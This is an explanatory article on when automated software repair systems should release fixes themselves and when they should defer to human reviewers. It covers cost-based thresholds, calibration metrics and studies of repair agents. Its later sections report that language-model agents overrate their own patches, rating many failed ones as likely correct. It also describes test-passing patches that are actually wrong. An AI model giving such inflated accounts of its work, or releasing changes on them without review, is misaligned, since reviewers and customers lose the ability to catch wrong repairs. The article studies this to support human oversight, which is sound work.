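# Confidence thresholds in automated software repair: when a system should act and when it should defer to people

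## What does a repair system decide when it acts or defers?

Automated software repair uses programs to correct faults in other programs. Monperrus (2018), in *Automatic Software Repair*, defines it as turning unacceptable behaviour into acceptable behaviour according to a specification, which may be a formal document, a set of tests, or just the expectation that the program will not crash. A repair system diagnoses a fault and produces a repair, which may be a patch (a change to the program's code) or an action on a running service, such as a restart. The system acts when it applies a repair without a person approving that particular repair, and defers when it passes the decision to a person.

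Early systems searched for patches. GenProg, developed at the University of Virginia, deleted, copied and swapped pieces of a program's code, ran the tests on each variant and made new variants from those that passed more tests. Other tools filled in templates or solved logical constraints. At an October 2024 seminar, reported in *Automated Programming and Program Repair* by Le Goues, Pradel and colleagues, Jooyong Yi illustrated the field's progress with results from two tools. jGenProg, introduced in 2017, correctly fixed 2% of 224 bugs in Defects4J, a benchmark of real Java bugs, while the newer SRepair correctly fixed 45% of 695 bugs in an extended version. By then most new tools used large language models. At first a model received one faulty function and returned a corrected one. With agents such as RepairAgent and AutoCodeRover, the model searches a whole repository, chooses which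 tool to use next and revises its patch based on the results. *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair* by Yang, Cai and colleagues (2025) now covers 66 language-model systems released up to April 2026. Such an agent can take a bug from report to finished patch without help, so who approves the patch is a practical question. The seminar's participants still listed the choice between an autonomous agent and a human in the loop among the obstacles to deployment.

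### From a crash to a released patch

In a hypothetical payment service, a customer deletes a saved card and then asks for a refund. The code looks up the card, gets back null (which means "nothing there"), and uses it as if it were a card. The program throws a null pointer exception, and the refund request fails.

The first step is detection. Monitoring software records the crash and files a bug report with a stack trace, the list of function calls in progress when the program stopped. Monperrus distinguishes between the failure, which is the behaviour someone observes, the error, which is the bad state that led to it, and the fault, which is the root cause in the code. Here the failure is the crash, the error is the null value passed through the program, and the fault is the missing code for handling deleted cards.

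Diagnosis means working back from the failure to the fault that caused it. The stack trace shows the line where the program stopped, which may not be the line that needs changing. Many tools therefore rank code locations by how likely each seems to contain the fault. An agent can also read the surrounding files and run tests.

The system then has to choose a patch. An older tool called PAR has a template for this kind of crash, which adds a null check just before the line that fails. In the payment service, that check would end the crashes, but it might also silently skip the refund, so the customer would never get the money. A better patch would send the refund by another route, perhaps back through the original transaction.

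Validation usually means running tests. A test that reproduces the crash must now pass, and the tests that passed before must still pass. A patch that meets both conditions is plausible but not necessarily correct. If no test checks that the money arrived, the patch that skips the refund is plausible too. *Automated Program Repair*, a 2019 review, calls such weak specifications the field's grand challenge. Release, the last step, merges the patch into the code base and puts it into service.

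*Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) describes a live deployment at Google in which an agent tried to repair 198 null pointer bugs in Java code. The agent made at most five attempts per bug, each of up to 25 steps. The system dropped patches that broke the build or the tests. A language model then judged the remaining patches against a model-written description of a good fix, and the system picked one patch per bug by majority vote. A person reviewed that patch, and it entered the code base only if an owner of the code accepted it.

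The system makes three decisions along this path. The first, the attempt decision, is whether to try a repair at all, and it comes before any patch exists. Under Google's policy for bugs that people report, a language model receives the bug's title and description and a summary of what the agent can do, and answers with one word, "success" or "failure". The score is the probability that the model assigns to "success", and the agent does not start if the score is below 0.5. Machine-reported bugs, such as the refund crash, skip this step because Cambronero and colleagues assume that a stack trace or a reproducing test makes them suitable.

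The show decision comes after validation, when the system either shows the patch to a person or discards it. By then it has far more information, including the patch, the test results and the record of what the agent did. In *Is Your Automated Software Engineer Trustworthy?*, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) test the attempt decision as the task of rejecting vague tickets and the show decision as the separate task of rejecting wrong patches. Separating them makes sense because a clear ticket can still lead to a wrong patch.

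The release decision is whether to put a patch into service without a person reviewing it. Google's system never makes this decision, because a person reviews every patch. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) outline how a system could make it. An agent reviews a finished patch and estimates its chance of success. Patches with low estimates go to human reviewers, and those with high estimates are released automatically. They add that this would be dangerous if the estimates were poorly calibrated.

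### Repairs to a running service

A patch takes time, and customers keep requesting refunds in the meantime. A repair system with access to the running service could restart it, roll it back to yesterday's version, or change a configuration setting so that refunds on deleted cards go to a manual queue. Monperrus calls changes to the code behavioural repair and changes to the running program's state or surroundings state repair. Restarting is the simplest state repair. Candea and colleagues refined it into the "microreboot", which restarts the smallest component first and then larger ones if the failure persists. Hosek and Cadar had a program switch to an older or newer version of itself when it failed, reasoning that new versions fix some bugs and introduce others.

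State repair happens while the program runs, so the system has to detect trouble from signs available in production rather than from a test suite. These signs are a crash, a violation of a condition that the program can check as it runs, or a departure from its usual behaviour. The system does much of the validation after it acts. For example, it restarts the service and then checks whether the crashes stop. In the refund case, a restart would not stop them, because the fault is still in the code and the next deleted card triggers it again. A rollback would work only if yesterday's version lacked the fault, and it would also remove every other change made since.

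The show and release decisions are nearly the same here, because the system produces a diagnosis and a proposed action, such as a rollback, rather than a patch to read. Either an engineer approves the rollback or the system performs it on its own.

### What the person receives

A repair system can defer in several ways, which require different things from people. Abstaining requires the least. The system either declines the bug or produces a patch and withholds it, and the report stays unchanged in the ordinary queue. This saves computing and reviewers' time, but the fault gets fixed only if someone reaches the report in the queue.

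Asking for missing information makes sense when the system could probably fix the bug if it knew more. In the design that Mathews and Nagappan propose, a vague ticket can go to a refinement step instead of straight to the agent. Vague tickets seem common. Mathews and Nagappan use 1,699 tickets from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues in open-source Python projects, and three developers had rated each ticket for clarity. Taking the most severe of the three ratings, 650 tickets were too vague to work from, though under that rule one developer's doubt is enough to classify a ticket as too vague. More computing does not always supply the missing information. In the refund crash, the code and the tests may not show where the money should go once the card is gone, but someone who knows the company's refund policy can answer that in a line.

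A system can also propose a patch for review, as Google's does. The reviewer then has to judge whether the finished change is right, which is a different task from diagnosing the fault.

An urgent alert interrupts an on-call engineer. It suits cases where delay does serious harm, such as when hundreds of refunds are failing every hour. It may have to go out before the diagnosis is complete, and it can go out while the agent is still working. Kaddour and colleagues collect estimates of success a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through a run, and suggest that a falling estimate could stop the run or call in a person early. A system can also combine these forms. For example, it might roll the service back on its own, alert the engineer, and leave a patch for review in the morning.

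### Ten invented repairs

At each decision point, the system can compare a confidence score with a threshold. The score is the system's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that a repair is correct. The system acts, or shows its patch, if the score is at or above the threshold. The table lists ten invented repairs, six of them correct, and the scores that three invented systems give each one.

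| Repair | Correct? | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 2 | yes | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 3 | yes | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 4 | yes | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 5 | no | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 6 | yes | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| 7 | yes | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| 8 | no | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 9 | no | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 10 | no | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

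The base rate is the share of all attempted repairs that are correct, here 60% for all three systems. Coverage is the share of cases on which a system does not abstain or defer. Suppose each system releases every repair at or above a confidence threshold of 0.70 and withholds the rest. System A releases nothing, so its coverage is zero. System B releases five repairs, four of them correct, for a coverage of 50%. System C releases all ten, including the four wrong ones.

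Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed success. For example, tasks given 80% confidence should succeed 80% of the time (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*). System B meets this standard, since four of the five repairs it rates at 80% are correct, as are two of the five it rates at 40%. System A also meets it, because it assigns 60% confidence to every repair and 60% of them are correct. System C fails because the four repairs it rates at 90% are all wrong.

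Discrimination is how well the estimates rank correct repairs above incorrect ones. The common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct repair has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Ties count as half, as in the formula in *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026). Six correct and four incorrect repairs can be paired in 24 ways. System A ties on every pair and scores 0.5, the same as guessing. System B gets 12 pairs right, ties on 10 and gets 2 wrong, so it scores 17/24, or about 0.71. System C gets every pair right and scores 1.

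So System A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't separate good repairs from bad ones. All ten repairs pass at any threshold up to 0.60, and none pass at a higher one. The treatment of ties matters because systems often give round numbers, which make ties common. The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print gives ties no credit, so under it System A would score 0 and System B 0.5.

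System C has the opposite problem, which is easier to fix. Anyone with a record of past outcomes can learn that its 0.90 means "wrong" and its 0.99 means "right", and relabel the numbers. A similar fix won't help System A because standard recalibration methods preserve the order of the estimates and so don't change AUROC, as *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) points out. Real code models can end up close to System A. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that recalibration brought the probabilities much closer to the outcomes, but their predictive skill stayed near zero.

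A base rate of 60% is high. Cambronero and colleagues ran their agent 20 times on each of 174 bugs that people had reported at Google, and about 11% of the attempts passed a test that the agent had not seen. For 27% of the bugs, at least one of the 20 attempts passed. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which dates from 2025, and newer models may well do better. With its threshold of 0.5, the attempt policy let through 39 of the 174 bugs, so coverage was 22% before anyone had looked at a patch.

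### Showing a patch and releasing it

A repair system can use one threshold to decide whether a patch is worth a reviewer's time and another to decide whether it is likely enough to be correct to release without review. The same wrong patch does different harm in the two cases. If a reviewer sees the null check that skips refunds, they will probably lose a few minutes and a little trust in the system, though they may miss the flaw. If the system releases the patch unreviewed, customers lose money until somebody notices. Each threshold should depend on how much harm errors and delays would cause, and a single number will rarely suit both. System B's five repairs at 0.80 would be worth reviewing, but few payment companies would release them unreviewed knowing that one in five is wrong.

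Showing patches to reviewers also requires less of the confidence estimates than releasing them does. A team with time to review ten patches a day needs the ten best, so a good ranking is enough. Google's show decision can work this way, with a cutoff that passes only the top quarter or top tenth of patches by score. Cambronero and colleagues likewise say that abstention does not need strict calibration, provided that more fixable bugs get higher scores. A ranking is not enough for release, because the top tenth of a poor batch may still be poor. Whoever sets the release threshold has to know what share of the patches above it are correct. An operator who trusted System C's estimates and released every patch rated 0.90 or higher would release four wrong repairs.

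## How confident should a system be before it acts?

The threshold for releasing a repair without review depends on the loss L when a wrong repair goes into service and the loss D from deferring (the reviewer's time plus the delay). Let p be the probability that the repair is correct. L counts only the extra harm from a wrong repair, such as lost refunds and the cleanup afterwards. It excludes the work of fixing the original fault, because someone still has to do that whether a reviewer or a customer finds out that the repair is wrong.

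If the system acts, the repair is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the average loss is (1 − p)L. If it defers to a reviewer who never makes a mistake, the cost is D every time. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p)L is less than D, which rearranges to:

p > 1 − D/L

If deferring costs $150 and a wrong repair costs $1,500, the confidence threshold is 1 − 150/1,500, or 0.90. If a wrong repair costs $150,000 instead, the threshold is 0.999. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the threshold is also 0.90 when deferring costs $15 and a wrong repair costs $150.

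This is Chow's rule, which comes from work on machines that read printed characters and could reject a character instead of guessing. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, count Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970 among the earliest studies of this reject option. The rule is usually stated with a penalty of 1 for an error and c for rejecting, where c corresponds to D/L here. The machine answers only if its confidence exceeds 1 − c, so a c of 0.2 gives a threshold of 0.8. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the rule doesn't need an exact probability. With a threshold of 0.8, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

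The estimate has to fall on the right side of the threshold, and when the threshold is 0.999, a small error can put it on the wrong side. Suppose a system assigns a 0.999 probability of success to repairs that succeed 99% of the time. If a wrong repair costs $150,000, releasing these repairs loses an average of $1,500 each, ten times the cost of a review. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data. A repair system that is overconfident about data races but accurate about null pointers could use a higher threshold for data races, even if both kinds of mistake cost the same.

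### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Reviewers miss some wrong repairs. If a reviewer misses a share m of them, deferring costs D plus the loss from the wrong repairs that get through, which averages (1 − p)mL. Comparing this with (1 − p)L gives a new condition for acting:

p > 1 − D/((1 − m)L)

The table applies both formulas with D at $150.

| Loss from a wrong repair | Threshold, perfect reviewer | Threshold, reviewer misses half |
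|---|---|---|
| $300 | 0.50 | 0 |
| $1,500 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| $15,000 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| $150,000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

A reviewer who misses half of the wrong repairs prevents only half of the harm, so the threshold is the same as if L were half as large. In the first row, review prevents at most $150 of expected loss and costs $150, so it is never worth paying for. Reviewers can also reject correct repairs, which lowers the threshold. In the $1,500 case with m at 0.5, if the reviewer rejects one correct repair in ten and each rejected repair would have saved $600 of work, the threshold drops from 0.80 to about 0.74.

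The formula justifies more automation when reviewers are worse because it only picks the cheaper of acting and deferring. Both may still be expensive. At the 0.80 threshold, each costs $300 per repair on average. Deferring to a perfect reviewer would cost $150, so the team might do better to improve its reviews than to adjust the threshold.

### When waiting is expensive

During an outage, most of the cost of deferring may come from the delay. Suppose refunds are failing, and each hour costs the payment company $600. If a reviewer needs an hour to respond, the cost of deferring, D, rises from $150 to $750. With L at $1,500, the threshold then falls from 0.90 to 0.50.

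That figure is a little too low, because acting at once saves the hour only if the repair works. A wrong repair leaves the refunds failing. The calculation therefore has to treat the benefit of a correct action and the harm of a wrong one separately. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) did this for LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. When a user opened an email, LookOut used a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

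Horvitz gives a value to each of four outcomes: acting when the user wants help, acting when the user doesn't, and not acting in either case. The threshold is the probability of the user wanting help at which acting and not acting have the same expected value. It equals the harm of a wrong action divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of a right one, both measured against not acting.

In the refund outage, the system either acts or defers to a reviewer. A wrong release costs $1,350 more than a review ($1,500 minus $150), and a correct one saves $750 ($150 for the review and $600 for the hour of failed refunds). The threshold is therefore 1,350/(1,350 + 750), or about 0.64. Without the outage, a correct release saves only the $150 review, and the threshold is 0.90 again, as in Chow's rule. An outage also lowers the threshold for dangerous repairs. If a wrong release costs $150,000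 (L) and the outage costs $15,000 an hour, the threshold falls from 0.999 to about 0.91.

In Horvitz's account, the threshold depends on the situation. It is lower when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help matters more then, and higher when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted interruption does more harm. For the same reason, a payment company might want a higher threshold for risky changes on its busiest shopping day, when a wrong repair would affect more customers.

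### Act, ask or do nothing

LookOut could also ask the user whether to schedule a meeting. Asking is less annoying than opening a calendar when the user doesn't want help, but slower when the user does. The system therefore has two confidence thresholds, and it does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

For a repair system, doing nothing means withholding the patch, and asking means proposing it for review. Suppose again that a correct repair saves $600 of an engineer's work, a review costs $150, and a wrong release loses $1,500. Assume also that the reviewer makes no mistakes and that no repair is urgent. Let p be the probability that the patch is correct. Withholding the patch gains nothing. Proposing it gains 600p − 150 on average, which is positive when p is above 0.25. Releasing it gains 600p − 1,500(1 − p) on average, which is better than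 proposing it when p is above 0.90. So the system should withhold the patch when p is below 0.25, propose it when p is from 0.25 to 0.90, and release it when p is higher.

Proposing a patch for review is the best option in the middle range of confidence only if review is cheap enough. If a review cost more than about $430 here, the system should withhold patches below a confidence of about 0.71 and release them above it.

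The lower threshold also shows why unfiltered patches can be a burden. About 11% of the agent's attempts on human-reported bugs at Google passed the hidden test. At $150 per review, reading every patch from a system with that success rate would pay off only if a correct patch saved more than $1,300.

Many teams will choose a threshold without estimating costs. Horvitz observes that such a choice still implies values, so a team can work backwards to check it. With a $150 review, a release threshold of 0.95 implies that a wrong repair costs $3,000. If the team believes the real figure is closer to $50,000, the threshold should be 0.997.

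The same check can be applied to Google's decision about whether to attempt a fix. Cambronero and colleagues used a separate set of bugs to choose their threshold of 0.5, which balanced precision (44% of accepted bugs were fixable) and recall (41% of fixable bugs were accepted). They left the cost of reviews and the value of fixes to future work. If their scores were calibrated probabilities, a threshold of 0.5 would mean that a wasted attempt loses as much as a successful one gains. That seems unlikely, since an attempt mostly uses computing time and a fix saves an engineer's time. But the scores are not calibrated, so the threshold can't be interpreted this way.

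### Who is better at this case?

The basic form of Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every deferral. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a penalty that can vary from case to case. A varying penalty suits software repair, since checking a one-line change takes less time than checking a change to ten files.

People's accuracy varies from case to case too. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, account for this with an approach they call learning to defer. In their example, a model detects melanoma but is often wrong about a type without pigment. A reject rule would send those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even less accurate on them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. They prove that learning to defer reduces to the ordinary reject rule when the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

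Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best rule when errors by the model and the expert are equally costly and asking is free. The model should defer when its own chance of being right is no higher than the expert's. They also allow a charge for consulting the expert, and *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) similarly writes the cost of deferral as a weighted expert error plus a fixed amount. If q is the probability that the person gets this case right, deferring costs (1 − q)L + D, so the system should act when:

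p > q − D/L

If D is $150 and L is $1,500, D/L is 0.10. If an engineer who knows the company's refund policy would fix a refund bug correctly 99% of the time, the threshold for that bug is 0.89. For a timing fault in old code that nobody on the team wrote, the engineer might be right only 70% of the time, so the threshold is 0.60. A system with 0.75 confidence in both repairs should defer the refund bug and act on the timing fault, even though the timing fault may look harder.

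The formula for careless reviewers is a special case of this one. A reviewer who approves every correct patch and misses a share m of the wrong ones avoids a bad release with probability 1 − m(1 − p). Substituting this probability for q gives the earlier threshold.

Learning to defer can also change how developers train a model. Mozannar and Sontag describe data with two groups of cases, where the expert is perfect on the larger group and a simple model can't fit both. A model trained alone fits both groups badly, but one trained together with the rule for deferring can specialise in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

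Getting the data is difficult. The method learns from examples of the expert's decisions, so a software team would need records of how its engineers handled similar bugs and whether they were right. The experiments so far also differ from software repair. Mozannar and Sontag used images, offensive language and chest X-rays, and Madras and colleagues simulated their decision-makers. Without training a model, a team can still roughly estimate q for different parts of its code and set its thresholds accordingly.

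### Turning the threshold into a penalty

A scoring rule for tests of AI models can express the same trade-off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argues that most tests encourage guessing. A correct answer earns a point, and "I don't know" earns the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing. One of the paper's examples is SWE-bench, which gives credit for a patch that passes the project's tests and none for admitting uncertainty.

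"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target t in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5 and 9 points for a target of 0.9. For 0.75 the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2.

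The penalty of 9 points matches the repair example with a threshold of 0.90. A correct release saves a $150 review, so if one point represents $150, a wrong release that costs $1,350 more than a review loses 9 points. If a wrong repair cost $150,000, the penalty would be 999 points.

Kalai and colleagues accept that a test can't easily base its confidence target on the real harm caused by errors, which differs between applications and users. They consider even an arbitrary target useful as long as the instructions state it. A model can then adjust its behaviour to each target, and the tester can check whether it does by comparing accuracy and error rates across targets.

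Training models to follow such targets has proved difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues put the target in the prompt but found that their method didn't learn distinct behaviour for different targets. The paper proposes another training method to address this. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids the problem by having the model state its confidence with each answer and applying the threshold afterwards. The training reward averages over all possible thresholds. When every threshold counts equally, the reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and the stated confidence. This favours both accurate answers and honest statements of confidence.

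In a repair system, applying the threshold outside the model lets an operator lower it during an outage and raise it afterwards without relying on the model to follow a new instruction correctly.

### Limiting the share of wrong repairs

Some teams would rather limit the error rate than estimate costs, for example by requiring that no more than 2% of released repairs be wrong. Selective classification, the study of classifiers that may decline to answer, takes this approach. El-Yaniv and Wiener measure such a classifier by its coverage, the share of cases it answers, and its risk, the average loss on those cases. If each wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and each correct answer as 0, the risk is the share of answers that are wrong.

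Lowering the threshold usually increases both coverage and risk, and plotting one against the other gives a risk-coverage curve. Of the ten invented repairs, System B releases five at a threshold of 0.80, with a risk of 20%, and all ten at 0.40, with a risk of 40%. System C can release six repairs at 0.99 with no errors, while System A can only release everything, at a risk of 40%, or nothing. A team with a 2% risk limit would look for the point on the curve with the highest coverage within that limit. System C could meet the limit, but Systems A and B would have to release nothing.

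If the limit on errors is very low, the system may release few repairs. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that guaranteeing zero errors can force a linear classifier, a common type, to reject everything. This is a worst case, and they also show that much better coverage is possible under more favourable conditions. Still, a team that demands near-perfect repairs should expect the system to defer often.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) treats limiting risk and minimising cost as separate models of the problem, and they can lead to different decisions on the same repairs. Suppose a system produces 90 repairs with a 99% chance of being correct and 27 with a 60% chance. Releasing all 117 gives an expected 11.7 wrong repairs, which exactly meets a 10% limit because the safe repairs bring down the average. If a review costs $150 (D) and a wrong repair costs $1,500 (L), releasing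 the 27 doubtful repairs loses $16,200 on average, while a perfect reviewer could check them for $4,050. Chow's rule would send all 27 for review because each has less than a 90% chance of being correct. A limit on average risk is a useful check on the whole system, but on its own it can let through individual repairs that are well worth reviewing.

### Learning the threshold from past repairs

These calculations assume p is known. In practice, a team has confidence scores of uncertain quality and a record of past repairs labelled correct or wrong. The team can use conformal risk control to choose a threshold from this record. It sets a limit on how often it will tolerate a wrong release, then looks for the lowest threshold that would have kept past errors below that limit, with a small safety margin.

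Suppose a team has 999 labelled repairs and wants at most a 1% chance that the next case ends in a wrong release. For each possible threshold, it counts the wrong repairs that the system would have released. It then adds one, as if the next case were a failure, and divides by 1,000. The result must be no more than 0.01, so the team picks the lowest threshold with nine or fewer wrong releases. This works even if the scores aren't calibrated, although poor scores will push the threshold up and leave fewer repairs to release.

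The 1% is a share of all cases, including those the system defers. If the system releases only a tenth of its repairs, up to 10% of the released ones could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. Limiting the error rate among released repairs requires a different method. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017), the user sets an acceptable risk, and the classifier rejects enough cases to meet it with high probability.

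Conformal risk control assumes that future cases resemble past ones, in the sense that the next case is equally likely to have appeared anywhere in the record. A new model version, a rewritten code base or a team that starts submitting harder bugs can break this assumption, and the old threshold then no longer has a guarantee. The labels also have to be right. If "correct" only means that a patch passed its tests, the method limits how many patches fail their tests, but not how many pass and are still wrong.

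Supporting a high threshold takes a lot of evidence. Under the rule of three, a team that sees no failures in n independent cases can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. This is because the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ when the failure rate is r, and this falls to 5% when r is close to 3/n. To support a threshold of 0.90, a team needs about 30 repairs without a failure. For 0.999 it needs about 3,000, and a single failure raises the requirement to around 4,700.

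All 3,000 cases have to come from repairs the system would release. If only one repair in ten scores high enough for release, the team has to collect about 30,000 repairs to get them. Google's live deployment on null pointer bugs covered 198 bugs. Even if the system had fixed all of them correctly, the rule of three would support a claim of only about 98.5% success.

A record with no failures can also combine easy and difficult repairs. Three thousand successes could include 2,900 trivial repairs and 100 difficult ones, and the difficult ones alone would support a success rate of only 97%. A team that wants 99.9% for difficult repairs has to count them separately, which takes even longer.

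### Fitting the threshold to the reviewers' time

A percentile cutoff, such as the top tenth that Google's show decision can use, requires no estimate of costs or probabilities. Cambronero and colleagues give two reasons for using one. It matches how a team budgets its time, because reviewers can read only so many patches, and it protects against drift in the scores. If a new model gives every patch a higher score, a fixed threshold of 0.80 will let many more through, while a top-tenth cutoff will still let through only a tenth.

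The drawback of sending reviewers only the top tenth of patches is that the number stays the same when quality changes. Reviewers still get that tenth in a bad week, even if none of it is worth reading, and in a good week the system withholds patches that are worth reviewing. With a cost-based threshold, quality stays fairly steady if the scores are reliable, but the number of patches can exceed what reviewers can handle.

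The two approaches are connected, because a shortage of reviewers raises the cost of deferring. In the earlier example, a correct repair saves $600. If reviewers have time for only ten of 40 patches that score above the lower threshold of 0.25, and the tenth-best has a 55% chance of being correct, reviewing that patch is worth $330 on average. Reviewing a different patch in its place costs the team that $330, so D rises from $150 to $330. The release threshold then falls from 0.90 to 0.78, though it would settle somewhat higher as the extra releases freed some of the reviewers' time.

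## How accurate are repair systems' estimates of their own success?

Tests of code models and repair agents have mostly found that their confidence ratings are too high and do little to separate good patches from bad ones. This is partly because of where the ratings come from.

### Sources of confidence

A language model writes a patch one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns each token a probability. A repair system can average or multiply these probabilities to estimate its confidence in the patch with almost no extra computation. The two methods can give very different results. If a patch has 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.98, the average is 0.98 and the product is about 0.36. Neither is a reliable measure of whether the patch works, because a high probability means only that a token is a likely continuation of the code before it. A patch that adds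 a null check can silently skip a refund, for example, and still receive high probabilities because null checks are common in code.

After the model has written the patch, the system can also use a second prompt to ask for the percentage probability that the patch is correct. Alternatively, the prompt can ask whether the patch is correct, true or false, and the system reads the probability that the model assigns to "true". Google's attempt decision uses this second method with the word "success".

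Measuring agreement among samples takes more computing because the system has to generate many patches for the same bug. If 18 out of 20 patches refund the original transaction, for example, the system's confidence in that repair is 0.90. However, the samples can agree on a mistake. Agreement is also harder to count for code than for one-word answers, because two patches can look different and behave identically.

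A separate reviewing agent, such as Google's patch validator, judges the finished patch. The agent can search the repository for code the patch affects. It often runs on the same model as the repair agent, but with different instructions.

The record of an agent's work may also help predict whether it succeeded. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) compared runs by three models on a benchmark of long programming tasks. The median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as the median successful one, and runs that included testing after the last edit had roughly twice the odds of success. The researchers didn't turn these signs into confidence estimates, and a long run may just mean that the task was hard.

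### Scoring the estimates

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the gap between stated confidence and actual success. To compute it, sort the repairs into bins by confidence, take the difference between the success rate and the average confidence in each bin, and average the differences, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (repairs in bin ÷ all repairs) × |success rate in bin − average confidence in bin|

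The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct repair and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A forecaster who always states the base rate r gets a Brier score of r(1 − r), which makes a natural baseline. The skill score is the improvement over that baseline:

Skill = 1 − Brier ÷ r(1 − r)

Perfect estimates have a skill score of 1, always stating the base rate scores 0, and anything worse is negative.

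System B, from the ten invented repairs, is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is 0. Among its repairs at 0.80 confidence, the four correct ones add 0.04 each to the Brier total and the wrong one adds 0.64. At 0.40, the two correct repairs add 0.36 each and the three wrong ones add 0.16 each. Dividing the total of 2.00 by ten repairs gives a Brier score of 0.20. The baseline is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, so the skill score is 0.17.

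| System | ECE | Brier score | Skill score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.37 | 0.32 | −0.35 | 1 |

Systems A and B have the same ECE, although only System B's scores help anyone choose between repairs. System C has the worst ECE and skill of the three, even though its scores rank the repairs perfectly. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. System C's ECE falls from 0.37 to 0.35 if its two scores share a bin.

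### Early code models

In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2, which newer models have long since replaced. The models completed single lines in open-source Python projects, wrote short functions and repaired one-line bugs. The expected calibration error (ECE) of confidence based on token probabilities ranged from 0.09 to 0.73. Of the completed lines with an average token probability above 90%, only 52% passed the tests.

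Codex was well calibrated when it predicted single tokens, the task it was trained on. Its estimates were less reliable for whole lines and for whether code would pass tests, which both depend on much more than the next token.

Repair had the worst expected calibration error (ECE). GPT-3.5 fixed 23 of 120 one-line bugs from Defects4J, or 19%. The ECE was 0.73 for its average token probability and 0.60 for its stated percentages. Asking for "true" or "false" worked much better, with an ECE of 0.04 and a skill score of 0.05. Spiess and colleagues note that Germany's weather service treats a skill score of 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast. But that score is only slightly better than answering "19%" for every bug would get, and with 23 successes the difference could easily be luck.

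### Agents on larger repairs

Kaddour and colleagues ran a harder test on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, whose reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across 4.1 files. Three models from late 2025 attempted the tasks, and a separate agent running on the same model then estimated each attempt's chance of success.

Before the work, the estimating agent saw the task description and could read the repository but couldn't change or run anything. After the work, it reviewed the repository with the patch applied. In a second version of that review, it was prompted to look for bugs before giving an estimate. The table shows the average estimates and how well they ranked the patches.

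| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

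Every average estimate was at least 20 percentage points too high. In the ordinary review, 72% of the failed patches were rated 0.70 or higher, so a release threshold of 0.70 would have let them through.

The ranking was not much better than chance. The results are also imprecise because each model had only 22 to 35 successes. The 95% intervals for AUROC after the work are 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT and 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude, so both include 0.5. All three models ranked their patches slightly better before seeing them than in the ordinary review, but none of these differences is statistically significant.

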